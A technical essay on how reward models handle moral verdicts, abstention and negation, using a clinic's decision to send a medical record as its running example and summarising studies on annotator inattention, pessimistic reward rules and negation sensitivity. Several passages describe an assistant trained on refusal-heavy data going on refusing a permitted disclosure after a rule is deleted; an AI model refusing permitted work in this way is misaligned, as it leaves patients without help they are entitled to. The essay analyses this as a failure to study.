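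The model follows its examples. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its choices on moral dilemmas. The average gap between the two shares was 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64, smaller than for a language model acting as judge. This is useful for adapting a reward model to a clinic's own standards, but the output still shows only which response is better, not whether either is wrong.

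Developers should be cautious about evidence counts from any neural network. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, cites proofs that common losses for training such networks are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. The network would then output an unlimited evidence count. Extra penalties and stopping training early can prevent this, but the size of the count then depends partly on those settings. The paper recommends treating the count as a rough guide.

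### Withholding a score

A developer could use any of these measurements to make a reward model abstain. *RewardUQ* calls a comparison confident only if the uncertainty intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A reward model could return "no verdict" whenever the intervals overlap, and the developer could pass the case to a person or, as in a 2026 system that Hahami and colleagues describe, to a stronger language model.

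Overlapping intervals are the wrong test for moral permission, though. If ten annotators agree that sending and declining are equally acceptable, both might score 0 with an uncertainty of 0.05. The intervals overlap, so the reward model would abstain even though the annotators had reached a verdict. Abstaining when the intervals are wide instead would avoid this mistake. Even then, abstention reflects only the uncertainty that the intervals measure, so an ensemble that can't detect disagreement among annotators won't abstain because of it.

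Language models don't reliably identify such cases. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on questions about preferences that the given information left open. The models made predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order, instead of abstaining. Offering an explicit "uncertain" answer stopped this only in some settings. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models failed to reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices. Sending an uncertain case to another model may therefore produce a confident answer without new evidence.

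### What annotators overlooked

None of these methods can detect the refusal that all ten annotators missed. Xing explains why with a model of how attention affects comparisons. Suppose Δ is how much better declining is than sending, on careful reflection. The log-odds that an annotator chooses declining are then

ℓ = h + a · Δ

where a measures attention to the difference and h is a habit unrelated to it, such as favouring the first response or the shorter one. An even split has log-odds of zero, which can arise in different ways:

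| Explanation | Δ | a | h | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Declining is much better, but nobody noticed why. | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotators partly noticed, but a habit favoured the other reply. | 4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any observed choice probabilities, any rewards and any non-negative levels of attention, setting h = ℓ − a · Δ for each pair reproduces the observations exactly. Even if habits are ruled out, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority did will still fit if attention can vary between pairs. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger network can settle which explanation is right.

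Even when researchers know the level of attention and there are no habits, inattention makes labels much less informative. Suppose declining is either 1 better or 1 worse than sending, and a researcher wants to find out which with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, she needs at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1, and no number is enough if it is 0.

Information about how annotators reached their choices could help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The choices gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but response times gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds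 of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

Applying this to the clinic requires care, because judging an angle differs from making a moral judgement. An annotator who never opens page four may answer as quickly as one who faces an easy case, so response time alone could mislead. A fast, even split would be suspicious, but a record of which pages the annotators opened would be better evidence. The most direct check is to show the refusal to the same ten people and ask them again. If their ratings change from 0 to −1, the first ratings recorded an oversight and not permission. This check only works when someone already suspects what the annotators missed. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions.

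### Evidence for and against a prohibition

A reward model could have two separate outputs, one estimating the evidence that an act is wrong and the other estimating the evidence that it is not wrong. This is a proposal, and the discussion below rests on reasoning, not experimental results.

The logician Nuel Belnap developed a suitable classification in the 1970s for computers that receive information from several sources. A computer may have been told that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or neither. Applied to "sending is wrong", his four values give these readings:

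| Evidence that sending is wrong | Evidence that it is not wrong | Belnap's value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | true | Sending is wrong. |
| low | high | false | Sending is not wrong. |
| low | low | neither | There is no verdict. |
| high | high | both | The evidence conflicts. |

If the outputs were counts of the annotators who judged sending wrong and not wrong, the ten who judged it optional would produce 0 and 10. The divided annotators would produce 5 and 5, since anyone who thinks sending is required also thinks it isn't wrong. The request that nobody judged would produce 0 and 0. Subtracting one count from the other would give 0 for both the divided and the unjudged request, so developers would have to keep the counts separate. Even separate counts wouldn't distinguish the annotators who missed the refusal from those who correctly judged sending optional, because both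 groups would produce 0 and 10.

"Not wrong" would now need its own evidence, much as Incurvati and Schlöder treat dissent as more than the absence of assent. To separate optional acts from required ones, developers would need the same two outputs for declining the act, as they would with a threshold on costs.

The labels would be simple to collect. An annotator who answers "wrong" adds to the first count, one who answers "not wrong" adds to the second, and one who answers "I cannot tell" adds to neither. Unfamiliar requests would be harder. Training corrects the outputs only on requests that annotators saw, so a network could output a high count for a new request that merely resembles an old one. Developers could lower both outputs when a method such as the Bayesian linear head indicates that the request is unfamiliar. They might also count how many people examined each case. Otherwise a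 case that ten annotators studied and couldn't decide would look the same as one that nobody examined.

Conflicting evidence would also remain ambiguous. If developers let each annotator who feels torn between two promises add half a vote to each side, ten such annotators produce the same counts as five annotators on each side. The clinic may be able to settle a disagreement between people by stating its policy, but this may not help someone torn between two promises, who may already know the policy.

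### What optimisation does with silence

An assistant has to do something even when a reward model has no verdict, since asking a question or waiting is also a choice. If sending and declining have equal scores, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model leaves the odds between them unchanged. The original model's odds then serve as the default, although nobody approved them as a moral judgement.

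Hahami and colleagues derive adjusted scores that developers could use in place of an uncertain one. When the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted score is μ − σ²/2β under a pessimistic rule and μ + σ²/2β under an optimistic one. The pessimistic rule comes from imagining an adversary who lowers the reward but is penalized for departing from the reward model's distribution over scores.

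Suppose the original model is equally likely to send or decline, both responses have a mean score of 0, and β is 0.5. Annotators have judged many refusals, so the score for declining is certain, while the score for sending has a variance of 1. The trained assistant then sends the record 12% of the time under the pessimistic rule, 50% if it uses the mean, and 88% under the optimistic rule. The missing verdict on sending therefore works almost like a prohibition under the pessimistic rule, gives no guidance under the mean, and works almost like an instruction to send under the optimistic rule.

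Pessimism favours declining here only because refusals are familiar. If both responses were equally uncertain, the adjustments would cancel and the assistant would again send half the time. Pessimism therefore favours the kind of response that annotators have judged most often. In a patient's emergency, declining to share a record could be the worse mistake, and a large stock of approved refusals would make the assistant too reluctant to share it.

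The strength of the pessimism also depends on how developers calculate it. Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score sending at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2, and the most pessimistic rule takes the lowest score, −2. With β at 0.25, the exact formula gives about −1.6, but the shortcut based on the variance gives about −4.5. That is lower than any member's score, and lower than the −2 the shortcut would give if all ten members scored sending at −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value.

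Pan and colleagues reduce the influence of uncertain scores without lowering them. A common form of training samples several responses to a prompt and encourages those that score above the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and a long, repetitive answer scores 20. A good answer scores 8, below the group's average of 9, so training discourages it. Their method gives scores with wide uncertainty intervals a weight near zero. Training then has little direct effect on the doubtful response, whose probability depends mostly on the original model and the other responses in the group.

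### Choosing a default

Developers who don't want to leave the default to those habits can choose between two general rules: whatever is not prohibited is permitted, or whatever is not permitted is prohibited. Under the first, the clinic's assistant may send a record if no rule mentions employers. Under the second, it must wait until a rule allows the disclosure.

People seem to infer from the rules they learn whether acts that no rule covers are permitted. In experiments reported in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), people who had learned prohibitions tended to treat such acts as permitted, while people who had learned permissions tended to treat them as forbidden. If annotators do the same, instructions that list categories of harm, as in Safe RLHF, would encourage them to pass a disclosure that the list omits, while a list of approved disclosures would encourage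 them to reject one that it omits. A reward model trained on their labels might learn either tendency, but it could also generalise in ways that no person would.

When a verdict is missing because it depends on an unknown fact, developers can base the default on how bad each error would be. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who must decide whether to act without knowing which choice is correct. The best policy is to act when the probability that acting is correct reaches a threshold. If wrongly sending a record is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the assistant should send it only if the patient is at least 90% likely to have signed.

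Laidlaw and Russell prove that clear-cut decisions can't reveal this threshold. Everyone sends the record when the signed form is in the file and withholds it when the patient has refused, however they weigh wrongly sending it against wrongly withholding it. To learn the default, developers need annotators' decisions about doubtful cases, particularly those near the threshold. Removing these cases from a dataset to reduce noise also removes the evidence about what to do when consent is uncertain.

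The reward for holding back has to reflect the threshold too. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives a language model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer that is correct with probability p then earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better only when p is below 0.5. With the same rewards for right and wrong choices, an assistant that should send a record only when p is above 0.9 would need a reward of 0.8 for holding back.

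Ordinary training often gives no such reward. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful, and standard training on questions with checkable answers rewards it no more than a wrong answer. In the paper's tests, language models were told the penalty for errors and asked to maximise their expected score. As the penalty rose, they soon scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

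Rewarding the reasoning as well as the final answer may help. *HumblePRM* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, rewarding some for the final answer and others for each step. On 1,200 questions with clear images, the two performed about equally well. On 931 questions with ambiguous images, the models trained on steps declined to answer, citing insufficient visual evidence, 62% of the time, compared with 48% for those trained on final answers and 49% before training. The paper's explanation is that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish a model that misread the image from one that recognised the ambiguity and answered anyway. Similarly, an assistant that sends a record without consent may have misread the file, or it may have noticed that the consent form was missing and sent the record anyway.

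## Negation in the sentence being judged

Responses often state moral verdicts as well as acting on them. The clinic's assistant might tell the employer that sending the record would be wrong, or tell a nurse that sending it would not be wrong. To score such replies, a reward model has to interpret the "not" in the text.

Most of the evidence on how models handle negation comes from language models that answer questions, not from reward models. A reward model may inherit the weaknesses of the language model it started as, but training on preferences could also reduce them or add others.

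### "Should" and "should not" in moral dilemmas

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether a language model's moral verdict depends on how the question is phrased. They gave 14 dilemmas to 16 models: eight commercial models from US developers, four models from Chinese developers, and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob.

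Each dilemma came with a proposal in one of four framings, such as "They should rob the store" or "They should not rob the store". The model had to answer "agree" or "disagree" and then give a paragraph of reasons. Each model answered each version 30 times, for 26,880 responses in all.

Agreeing with "should" and agreeing with "should not" are opposite verdicts, so Elkins and Chun converted the answers to a common scale. They scored "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0, then subtracted the score from 1 if the proposal said "should not". The average of the converted scores is the model's endorsement rate for the act. The Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the framings minus the lowest, so 0 means the framing made no difference and 1 means it reversed every answer.

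| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should [act]. | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not [act]. | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should [reach the goal] even if it means they must [act]. | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not [reach the goal] if it means they must [act]. | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models disagreed with 77% of the simple "should not" proposals, and the conversion counts each disagreement as an endorsement. This does not mean that they usually approved of robbery and similar acts. They agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, almost as if the "not" were missing.

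The commercial models changed less on average, but partly because large swings in opposite directions offset each other. On the robbery, the US models' endorsement rate rose from 40% to 98% when the proposal changed from "should" to "should not". In the medical dilemmas, the commercial models' rate fell from 41% to 7%. Across all four framings, the index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small open models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71, higher than one of the small open models. Elkins and Chun caution that the groups differ in size and in how the models were run, so the comparison doesn't show that openness causes instability.

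Reasoning before answering seems to help. The index was 0.20 for a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first and 0.47 for the version that doesn't, but that is one pair of models from one developer. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports that reasoning reduced the effect in some cases but not all. Random variation between answers probably doesn't explain the instability, because the index did not fall when the researchers removed the randomness from seven models' answers.

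### Why the endorsement rate is an upper bound

Someone who rejects "They should not rob the store" says only that robbing it is not wrong, while someone who agrees with "They should rob the store" asserts an obligation. The conversion gives both answers a 1. Elkins and Chun describe the rate as an upper bound on real endorsement because it also counts people or models whose answers mean only that the act is permissible. In their companion audit, they used the same conversion but treated disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act.

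The two longer framings change more than the "not", since they also mention the goal, add a condition and negate a different part of the sentence. Consider "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." A model that condemns the robbery might still reject this sentence because it seems to say that the daughter should not be saved. The conversion would then record the rejection as an endorsement of robbery. Elkins and Chun therefore attribute the small models' 100% to the framing as a whole, not to negation alone. Conditional verdicts also pose their own difficulties, even without a "not".

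To see how often the conversion was misleading, two trained annotators read 198 responses, deliberately including a large share with negated proposals. They sorted the responses into five classes by stance on the act. They agreed on 82% of the responses, and the project lead settled the disagreements.

| Class | Responses |
|---|---|
| Opposes the act | 110 |
| Supports the act | 64 |
| Uncertain, or says that it depends | 12 |
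| Refuses, or gives no valid answer | 11 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 |

The conversion counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of them (38%) did not support the act. Of these, 25 opposed it, eight were uncertain, five were refusals and one called the act permissible. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be between 29% and 48%. Almost all the errors overstated support, since the conversion missed only one of the 64 responses that did support the act.

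The 25 opposed responses suggest that models sometimes answered a different question. The prompt did not define "agree", so a model could have written "disagree" to mean that it disapproved of the robbery, even though the proposal also said not to rob the store. In 13% of the 198 responses, the reasons contradicted the answer. The share was 32% for the small open models and below 5% for each of the other groups. Since the models answered before giving reasons, a contradiction could also mean that a model corrected its answer while explaining it.

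The effect of simple negation looks much smaller in the annotators' labels. After weighting the sample to match the full set of responses, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of responses to "should" proposals supported the act, compared with 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negated framing. These figures combine all 16 models, so they don't rule out large effects in the small open models. They are still a reason not to read the jump from 24% to 77% as a change in moral views.

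Elkins and Chun also tried to replace the annotators with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but it never used the classes for uncertainty and refusal. They scored it on each class with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.88 on both "supports" and "opposes", but its average over all five classes was 0.35, half the 0.70 they had required in advance. That average implies a score of zero on the other three classes. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, used only "supports" and "opposes".

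Overall accuracy can't reveal this failure. In this sample, a judge that used only those two classes could be right on up to 174 of the 198 responses, or 88%. Developers who use AI systems to label preference data could miss the cases that have no verdict and still see high agreement with human labels.

### When both answers should be "disagree"

Elkins and Chun argue that a coherent model satisfies p₀ + p₁ = 1, where p₀ is the share of answers that agree with "should" and p₁ is the share that agree with "should not". The sum was 0.46 for the small open models, 0.92 for the US models and 1.16 for the Chinese models.

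The rule fails for optional acts, because "should" and "should not" are contraries. When the patient has agreed to disclosure and nobody is owed an answer, a coherent model would disagree with both proposals every time. The table gives results for this model and four others on a polarity pair about sharing the record.

| Model's behaviour | p₀ | p₁ | Sum | Index on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
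| Judges sharing wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judges not sharing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judges sharing optional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagrees with every proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A model that correctly judges sharing optional gets the worst possible index, as does one that disagrees with everything, while a model that answers at random gets a perfect index. If a coherent model judges a share q of the acts optional, its sum is 1 − q. The small open models' sum of 0.46 is therefore what coherent models would get if they judged 54% of the acts optional.

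Elkins and Chun recognise this possibility and set it aside because the annotators found only one response in 198 that called an act permissible but not required. That is good evidence that permission does not explain most of the double disagreements in their data. It is weaker evidence about how the models would have answered in a freer format, since they could choose only "agree" or "disagree". Some of the dilemmas do seem to allow the verdict "permissible but not required". One is whether a parent in poverty should take a well-paid job in weapons manufacturing, and many people would say that either choice is permissible.

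A sum above 1 is harder to justify, because it means that a model agrees with "should" and "should not" more often in total than a single set of consistent verdicts would allow. Someone who accepts conflicting obligations could agree with both, but the results give no evidence that the models' answers reflect this view.

A better pair would be "Sharing the record is wrong" and "Sharing the record is not wrong". Exactly one of these sentences is true whether the act is forbidden, required or optional, so the two rates must sum to 1 for any model that gives a verdict on each act. A model that answers at random would still pass, so researchers would also need cases where the right answer is known.

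### How language models process "not"

Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to words such as "rob" without fully processing the "not" in front of them, but they could not check this from the answers alone. Other researchers have looked inside language models, using factual questions instead of moral ones.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Six open models chose the right ending for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

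The "not" did affect the models' predictions. Suppose a model gives "bird" 50 times the probability of "dog" after the positive sentence, but only twice the probability after the negated one. It still ranks the wrong word higher after the negated sentence, but the negation has moved the odds in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues call this sensitivity and found it in 95% to 98% of pairs.

The researchers traced many of the errors to the attention modules in the later layers, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model produces its answer. These modules favoured words associated with the subject, such as "fly" in a sentence about a bird, whether or not the sentence was negated. When the researchers blocked this transfer of information, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 51% to 68% in Llama 3.1 and from 45% to 66% in Mistral 7B. They tried every layer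 as the starting point for the block and reported the best result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two ways a model might process "not gas". It could suppress words related to gas, or construct a representation of the alternative, such as "solid". They looked at which words the attention modules in the middle layers made more or less likely, and found both processes, with construction more common. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated phrase's meaning, as labelled by another language model. In more than 30%, a layer suppressed a word related to the original concept.

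Construction, which replaces a negated idea with a nearby positive one, works well when the model only needs an example. But "solid" is a contrary of "gas", not its contradictory, because a liquid is neither. A model that treated the moral verdict "not wrong" in the same way might arrive at "right" or "required" and lose the optional acts in between. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

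In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in newer models. They added a negation to questions that a model had already answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, so a model might still say "Madrid". The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. A person might suspect a typing error in such odd questions, but the models were also more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

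Yoon and colleagues explain the mechanism somewhat differently from Zhou and colleagues. In the models they examined, negation weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", strengthened the general idea of a city, and promoted a default city such as Paris. The default stayed much the same whatever answer the question excluded. If the default was the excluded answer, the model was especially likely to repeat it. In one attention component of Gemma 3 12B, the share of attention on words such as "Spain", which point to the original answer, fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided that answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated it. The mechanism operated in both cases but was too weak in the second.

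Their remedy is a form of training that exaggerates the change the model already makes. Suppose the original question gives "Madrid" a raw score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 4, and the negated question gives them 7 and 6. The negation has moved the scores in the right direction, by −3 and +2, but "Madrid" still leads. The training target multiplies both changes by the smallest factor β that puts another answer ahead by a set fraction of the original lead. If the fraction is one half, the required lead is 3, and

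(4 + 2β) − (10 − 3β) = 3, so β = 1.8

The target scores are then 4.6 for "Madrid" and 7.6 for "Paris". A more confident original answer requires a larger correction.

After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer for 97% of the negated questions from the dataset used for training, up from 58%, and for 85% of those from five other datasets, up from 47%. At least 97% of the new answers were still of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for one. Direct preference optimisation, a preference-training method, taught the model to avoid its original answer, such as "Madrid", but often not what the question asked for. The model changed its answer every time on the first dataset, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right type.

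Yoon and colleagues tested the remedy on factual answers, where almost any other city can serve as the replacement. Replacing "wrong" in a moral verdict is harder, because "not wrong", "required" and "undecided" all differ from "wrong" and only one of them may fit. It is unknown whether their training would help a reward model. A reward model's score usually comes from the network's final layer, after the late attention modules that Zhou and colleagues found to cause errors. Training on preferences may adjust those modules, but only if the data contain pairs that differ in what "not" applies to.

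### Tests of reward models

No published benchmark appears to test how a trained text reward model scores the four verdicts as answers to the same moral question. Several studies come close in different ways.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten open scalar reward models. They recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?", then repeated the test with "worst" in place of "best". If the models treated "worst" as the reverse of "best", a word that scored highly on one question would score badly on the other. Many words did, but many others scored badly on both, and a few scored well on both, including non-committal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible".

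"Worst" is an opposite of "best", not its negation, so this is only indirect evidence about "not". It does show that these models don't simply reverse their scores when the question is reversed. That is encouraging, because reversal would turn a prohibition into an obligation. The high scores for "depends" are more worrying, because a reward model might score "I have no view" highly for sounding modest, even when the facts settle the question.

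*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for images more directly. People judged whether 600 generated images met requests such as "a non-wooden bench", and their judgements were compared with six automatic scores, including reward models trained on people's preferences between images. Rank agreement with the human judgements was at most 28 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the scores could not be used to tell whether an image met a negated requirement. Of eight models that answered questions about the images, seven did better than these scores. But all eight agreed less with people when the question contained the negation ("Is the bench non-wooden?") than when it asked whether the bench was wooden. These results concern colours, materials and positions, and an image model may fail for reasons that don't apply to text.

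Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, reported that learned measures for automatically grading text were also insensitive to negation. They trained a new version on pairs of sentences with and without negation, and it handled negated sentences far better without losing accuracy on other changes. Similar training data may therefore help reward models too.

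Robustness tests for text reward models mostly check that rankings stay the same under changes that shouldn't affect them. *reWordBench* (2025) made such changes to the wording of prompts and responses, and found that leading reward models were brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 types of change in the benchmark. A negation test needs changes that should alter the ranking, because a reward model that ignored the word "not" could do well on a test where the correct ranking never depends on it.

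Moral benchmarks that pair acceptable conduct with unacceptable conduct test whether a reward model can tell right from wrong, but not whether it can tell permission from obligation, or either from the absence of a verdict. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses such pairs, drawn from two existing collections of moral examples, to test whether reward models prefer the acceptable conduct. For one collection, it omits the sentence stating the moral norm, so the model has to recognise the norm from the situation.

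### A test with four answers

The following test would fill the gap. It is a proposal, and no results for it exist. Researchers would write a short description of a case, ask "Would it be wrong for the clinic to send the record?", and have the reward model score four answers:

- **Wrong:** "It is wrong to send the record."
- **Not wrong:** "It is not wrong to send the record."
- **Wrong not to:** "It is wrong not to send the record."
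- **No view:** "I cannot yet tell whether it is wrong to send the record."

The answers stay the same while one or two facts in the description change. A coherent reward model should score different answers highest as those facts change.

| Fact in the description | Answer that should score highest |
|---|---|
| The patient has refused consent. | Wrong |
| The patient needs the employer to have the record today, and the clinic has promised to send it. | Wrong not to, or not wrong |
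| The patient has agreed, and nothing requires the clinic to answer. | Not wrong |
| The consent form is missing. | No view |

The promised record has two true answers because a required act is also not wrong, assuming that obligations don't conflict. "Wrong not to" is more informative, so annotators would probably prefer it, but scoring "not wrong" slightly higher would not be a logical mistake. Both should score above "wrong" and "no view".

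A scalar reward model could pass this test, because it only has to rank four sentences correctly in each case. That requires neither a zero point nor a way to leave two responses unranked. A failure would therefore suggest a problem with what the model learned rather than with the form of its output.

Counting correct top answers isn't enough, though, because a model may have a general liking for one answer. Suppose it gives these scores:

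| | Wrong | Not wrong | Lead of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has refused. | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The patient has agreed. | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The reward model scores "wrong" above "not wrong" in both cases, which is an error when the patient has agreed. But the lead of "wrong" is 1.2 smaller in that case, so the facts do affect the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of preferring "wrong" to "not wrong" are about 3.3 times as high when the patient has refused as when the patient has agreed. Zhou and colleagues found the same combination of sensitivity and error in language models.

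The change in the lead also removes two distractions. If the score for answer a in case s is

r(s, a) = f(s, a) + c(s) + h(a)

where f measures how well the answer fits the case, c is an arbitrary shift for the case and h is a fixed liking for the answer, then c cancels within each case and h cancels between cases. Only f remains. For a pairwise preference model, researchers can use the log-odds of its preference between two answers in place of the difference in scores.

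Four comparisons of this kind would cover the distinctions that matter:

| Distinction | What should increase |
|---|---|
| Prohibition from permission | The lead of "wrong" over "not wrong", when the patient has refused instead of agreed |
| Obligation from permission | The lead of "wrong not to" over "not wrong", when the clinic has promised the record instead of merely having consent |
| No verdict from permission | The lead of "no view" over "not wrong", when the form is missing instead of signed |
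| No verdict from prohibition | The lead of "no view" over "wrong", when the form is missing instead of recording a refusal |

A model that ignored "not" would show no change in the first comparison. A model that confused inner and outer negation would show no change in the second, because "wrong not to" and "not wrong" would rise and fall together. A model that treated silence as permission would fail the third, and one that treated uncertainty as prohibition would fail the fourth.

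Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 language models on questions with the same meaning but different forms of negation, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points, so each of the four answers should appear in several forms. "It is permissible to send the record" expresses the outer negation without a "not", and "It is wrong to withhold the record" does the same for the inner negation. If a reward model handles these versions but fails on the originals, the problem is in reading "not" rather than in telling the verdicts apart.

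Hasan and colleagues also found that most models favoured either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. They report a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct or on those where "no" is correct, whichever is lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The four-answer test could likewise report the lowest accuracy across its four cases. A reward model that always preferred "no view" would average 25% accuracy across the cases but score zero on this measure.

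Length and style also affect scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model, judging answers about the capital of Italy, scored "Rome" above "It is Rome". The "no view" answer is the longest of the four, so researchers should test shorter versions of it and longer versions of the others. A fixed effect of length would cancel in the comparisons but could still change which answer scores highest.

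Several people should judge each case independently, choosing from all four answers, and the test should include many acts that they agree are optional. The dilemmas in Elkins and Chun's audit would be unsuitable because almost none of the responses treated the act as permissible but not required. The cases should also cover more than medical records, since a reward model might have learned to associate "record" with "consent" and "wrong" without representing what any of the sentences mean.

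Adding "The clinic should send the record" and "The clinic should not send the record" would test whether the model treats contraries correctly. When the patient has agreed and nothing requires the clinic to answer, both should score below "not wrong". A model that always ranks one of them first would make the same mistake that is built into scoring with the p₀ + p₁ = 1 rule.

Even a perfect result would show only that the model correctly scores sentences about what is right or wrong. A reward model might give "It is not wrong to send the record" the highest score and still score a reply that sends it much lower than a polite refusal. Researchers should therefore run the same cases with replies that send the record, decline, or ask for the missing form. If the model ranks the sentences correctly but the actions incorrectly, an assistant trained on its scores could accurately describe the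 patient's permission and still refuse to send the record.

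## Negation in the rule given to the reward model

A rule-conditioned reward model reads a written principle or rubric along with the prompt and the response. It assigns a score r(x, y, p), where x is the prompt, y the response and p the rule, so changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two responses. For example, a clinic might supply the rule "Do not send a record without the patient's consent". If the clinic's policy changes, a developer can edit the rule instead of collecting new comparisons and training a new model.

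Giving the reward model a written rule seems to avoid some of the limits of labels and scores, because a rule can state that an act is optional. This helps only if the model responds correctly when someone adds "not" or "need not" to the rule.

### Four edits of "be concise"

Suppose the rule is "Be concise", and the model scores a short and a long reply to the same question that are otherwise equally good. A developer could change the rule in four ways.

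| Edit | New rule | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "Be long-winded." | The long reply ranks higher. |
| Prohibition | "Do not be concise." | The long reply ranks higher. |
| Withdrawal | "You need not be concise." | Length favours neither reply. |
| Deletion | No rule about length | The model's existing preferences decide. |

"Be long-winded" and "Do not be concise" both favor the long reply over the concise one, but they differ on a third reply of medium length. "Concise" and "long-winded" are contraries, so a reply can be neither, as the medium one is. "Be long-winded" ranks the medium reply below the long one. Both of these replies satisfy "Do not be concise", so that rule gives no reason to prefer either.

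Taken literally, the withdrawal "You need not be concise" denies an obligation and is compatible with a ban on short replies. People usually take it to allow both short and long replies. The table follows this reading, so length should count neither for nor against a reply. A developer who only wants to drop the demand for brevity, and accepts whatever length preference the model has otherwise, could delete the rule.

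### When the model already favours long answers

Withdrawal and deletion have the same effect on a model with no preference about length, but different effects if training has left the model with a bias towards long answers. Suppose this bias adds 1.5 to the long reply's score, the rule "Be concise" subtracts 3 from it, and the short reply is now slightly clearer, which adds 0.5 to its own score. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

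| Rule | Effect of length on the long reply's score | Lead of the long reply | Probability of preferring the long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "Do not be concise." | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| "You need not be concise." | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| No rule | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The reward model scores the clearer reply higher after a correct withdrawal of the rule, but scores the longer reply higher after the rule is deleted. This happens because the old rule had suppressed a learned preference for length.

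Adding the "need not" sentence lowers the long reply's score by 1.5 from its value in the last row, where the instruction is deleted. "Be concise" shifts the scores in the same direction, but twice as far. If the model treated "need not" as "must not", the scores would move the opposite way, and if it ignored the sentence, they would be the same as after deletion.

The same problem could arise with the clinic's records. Suppose its old rule was "Do not send records to employers", and the reward model has learned from general safety data to score refusals highly. Deleting the rule would leave that tendency in place, and the assistant might go on refusing. The clinic would have to state that the assistant may send the record or decline, and the statement would need enough weight in the model's scoring to cancel the tendency. In von Wright's terms, deletion leaves at most a weak permission,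 while an explicit withdrawal grants a strong one.

### How SALMON trained on negative principles

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an early rule-conditioned reward model and used it to produce an assistant called Dromedary-2. Both models started from LLaMA-2-70b, an older, openly available language model. They deliberately included negated rules in the training data.

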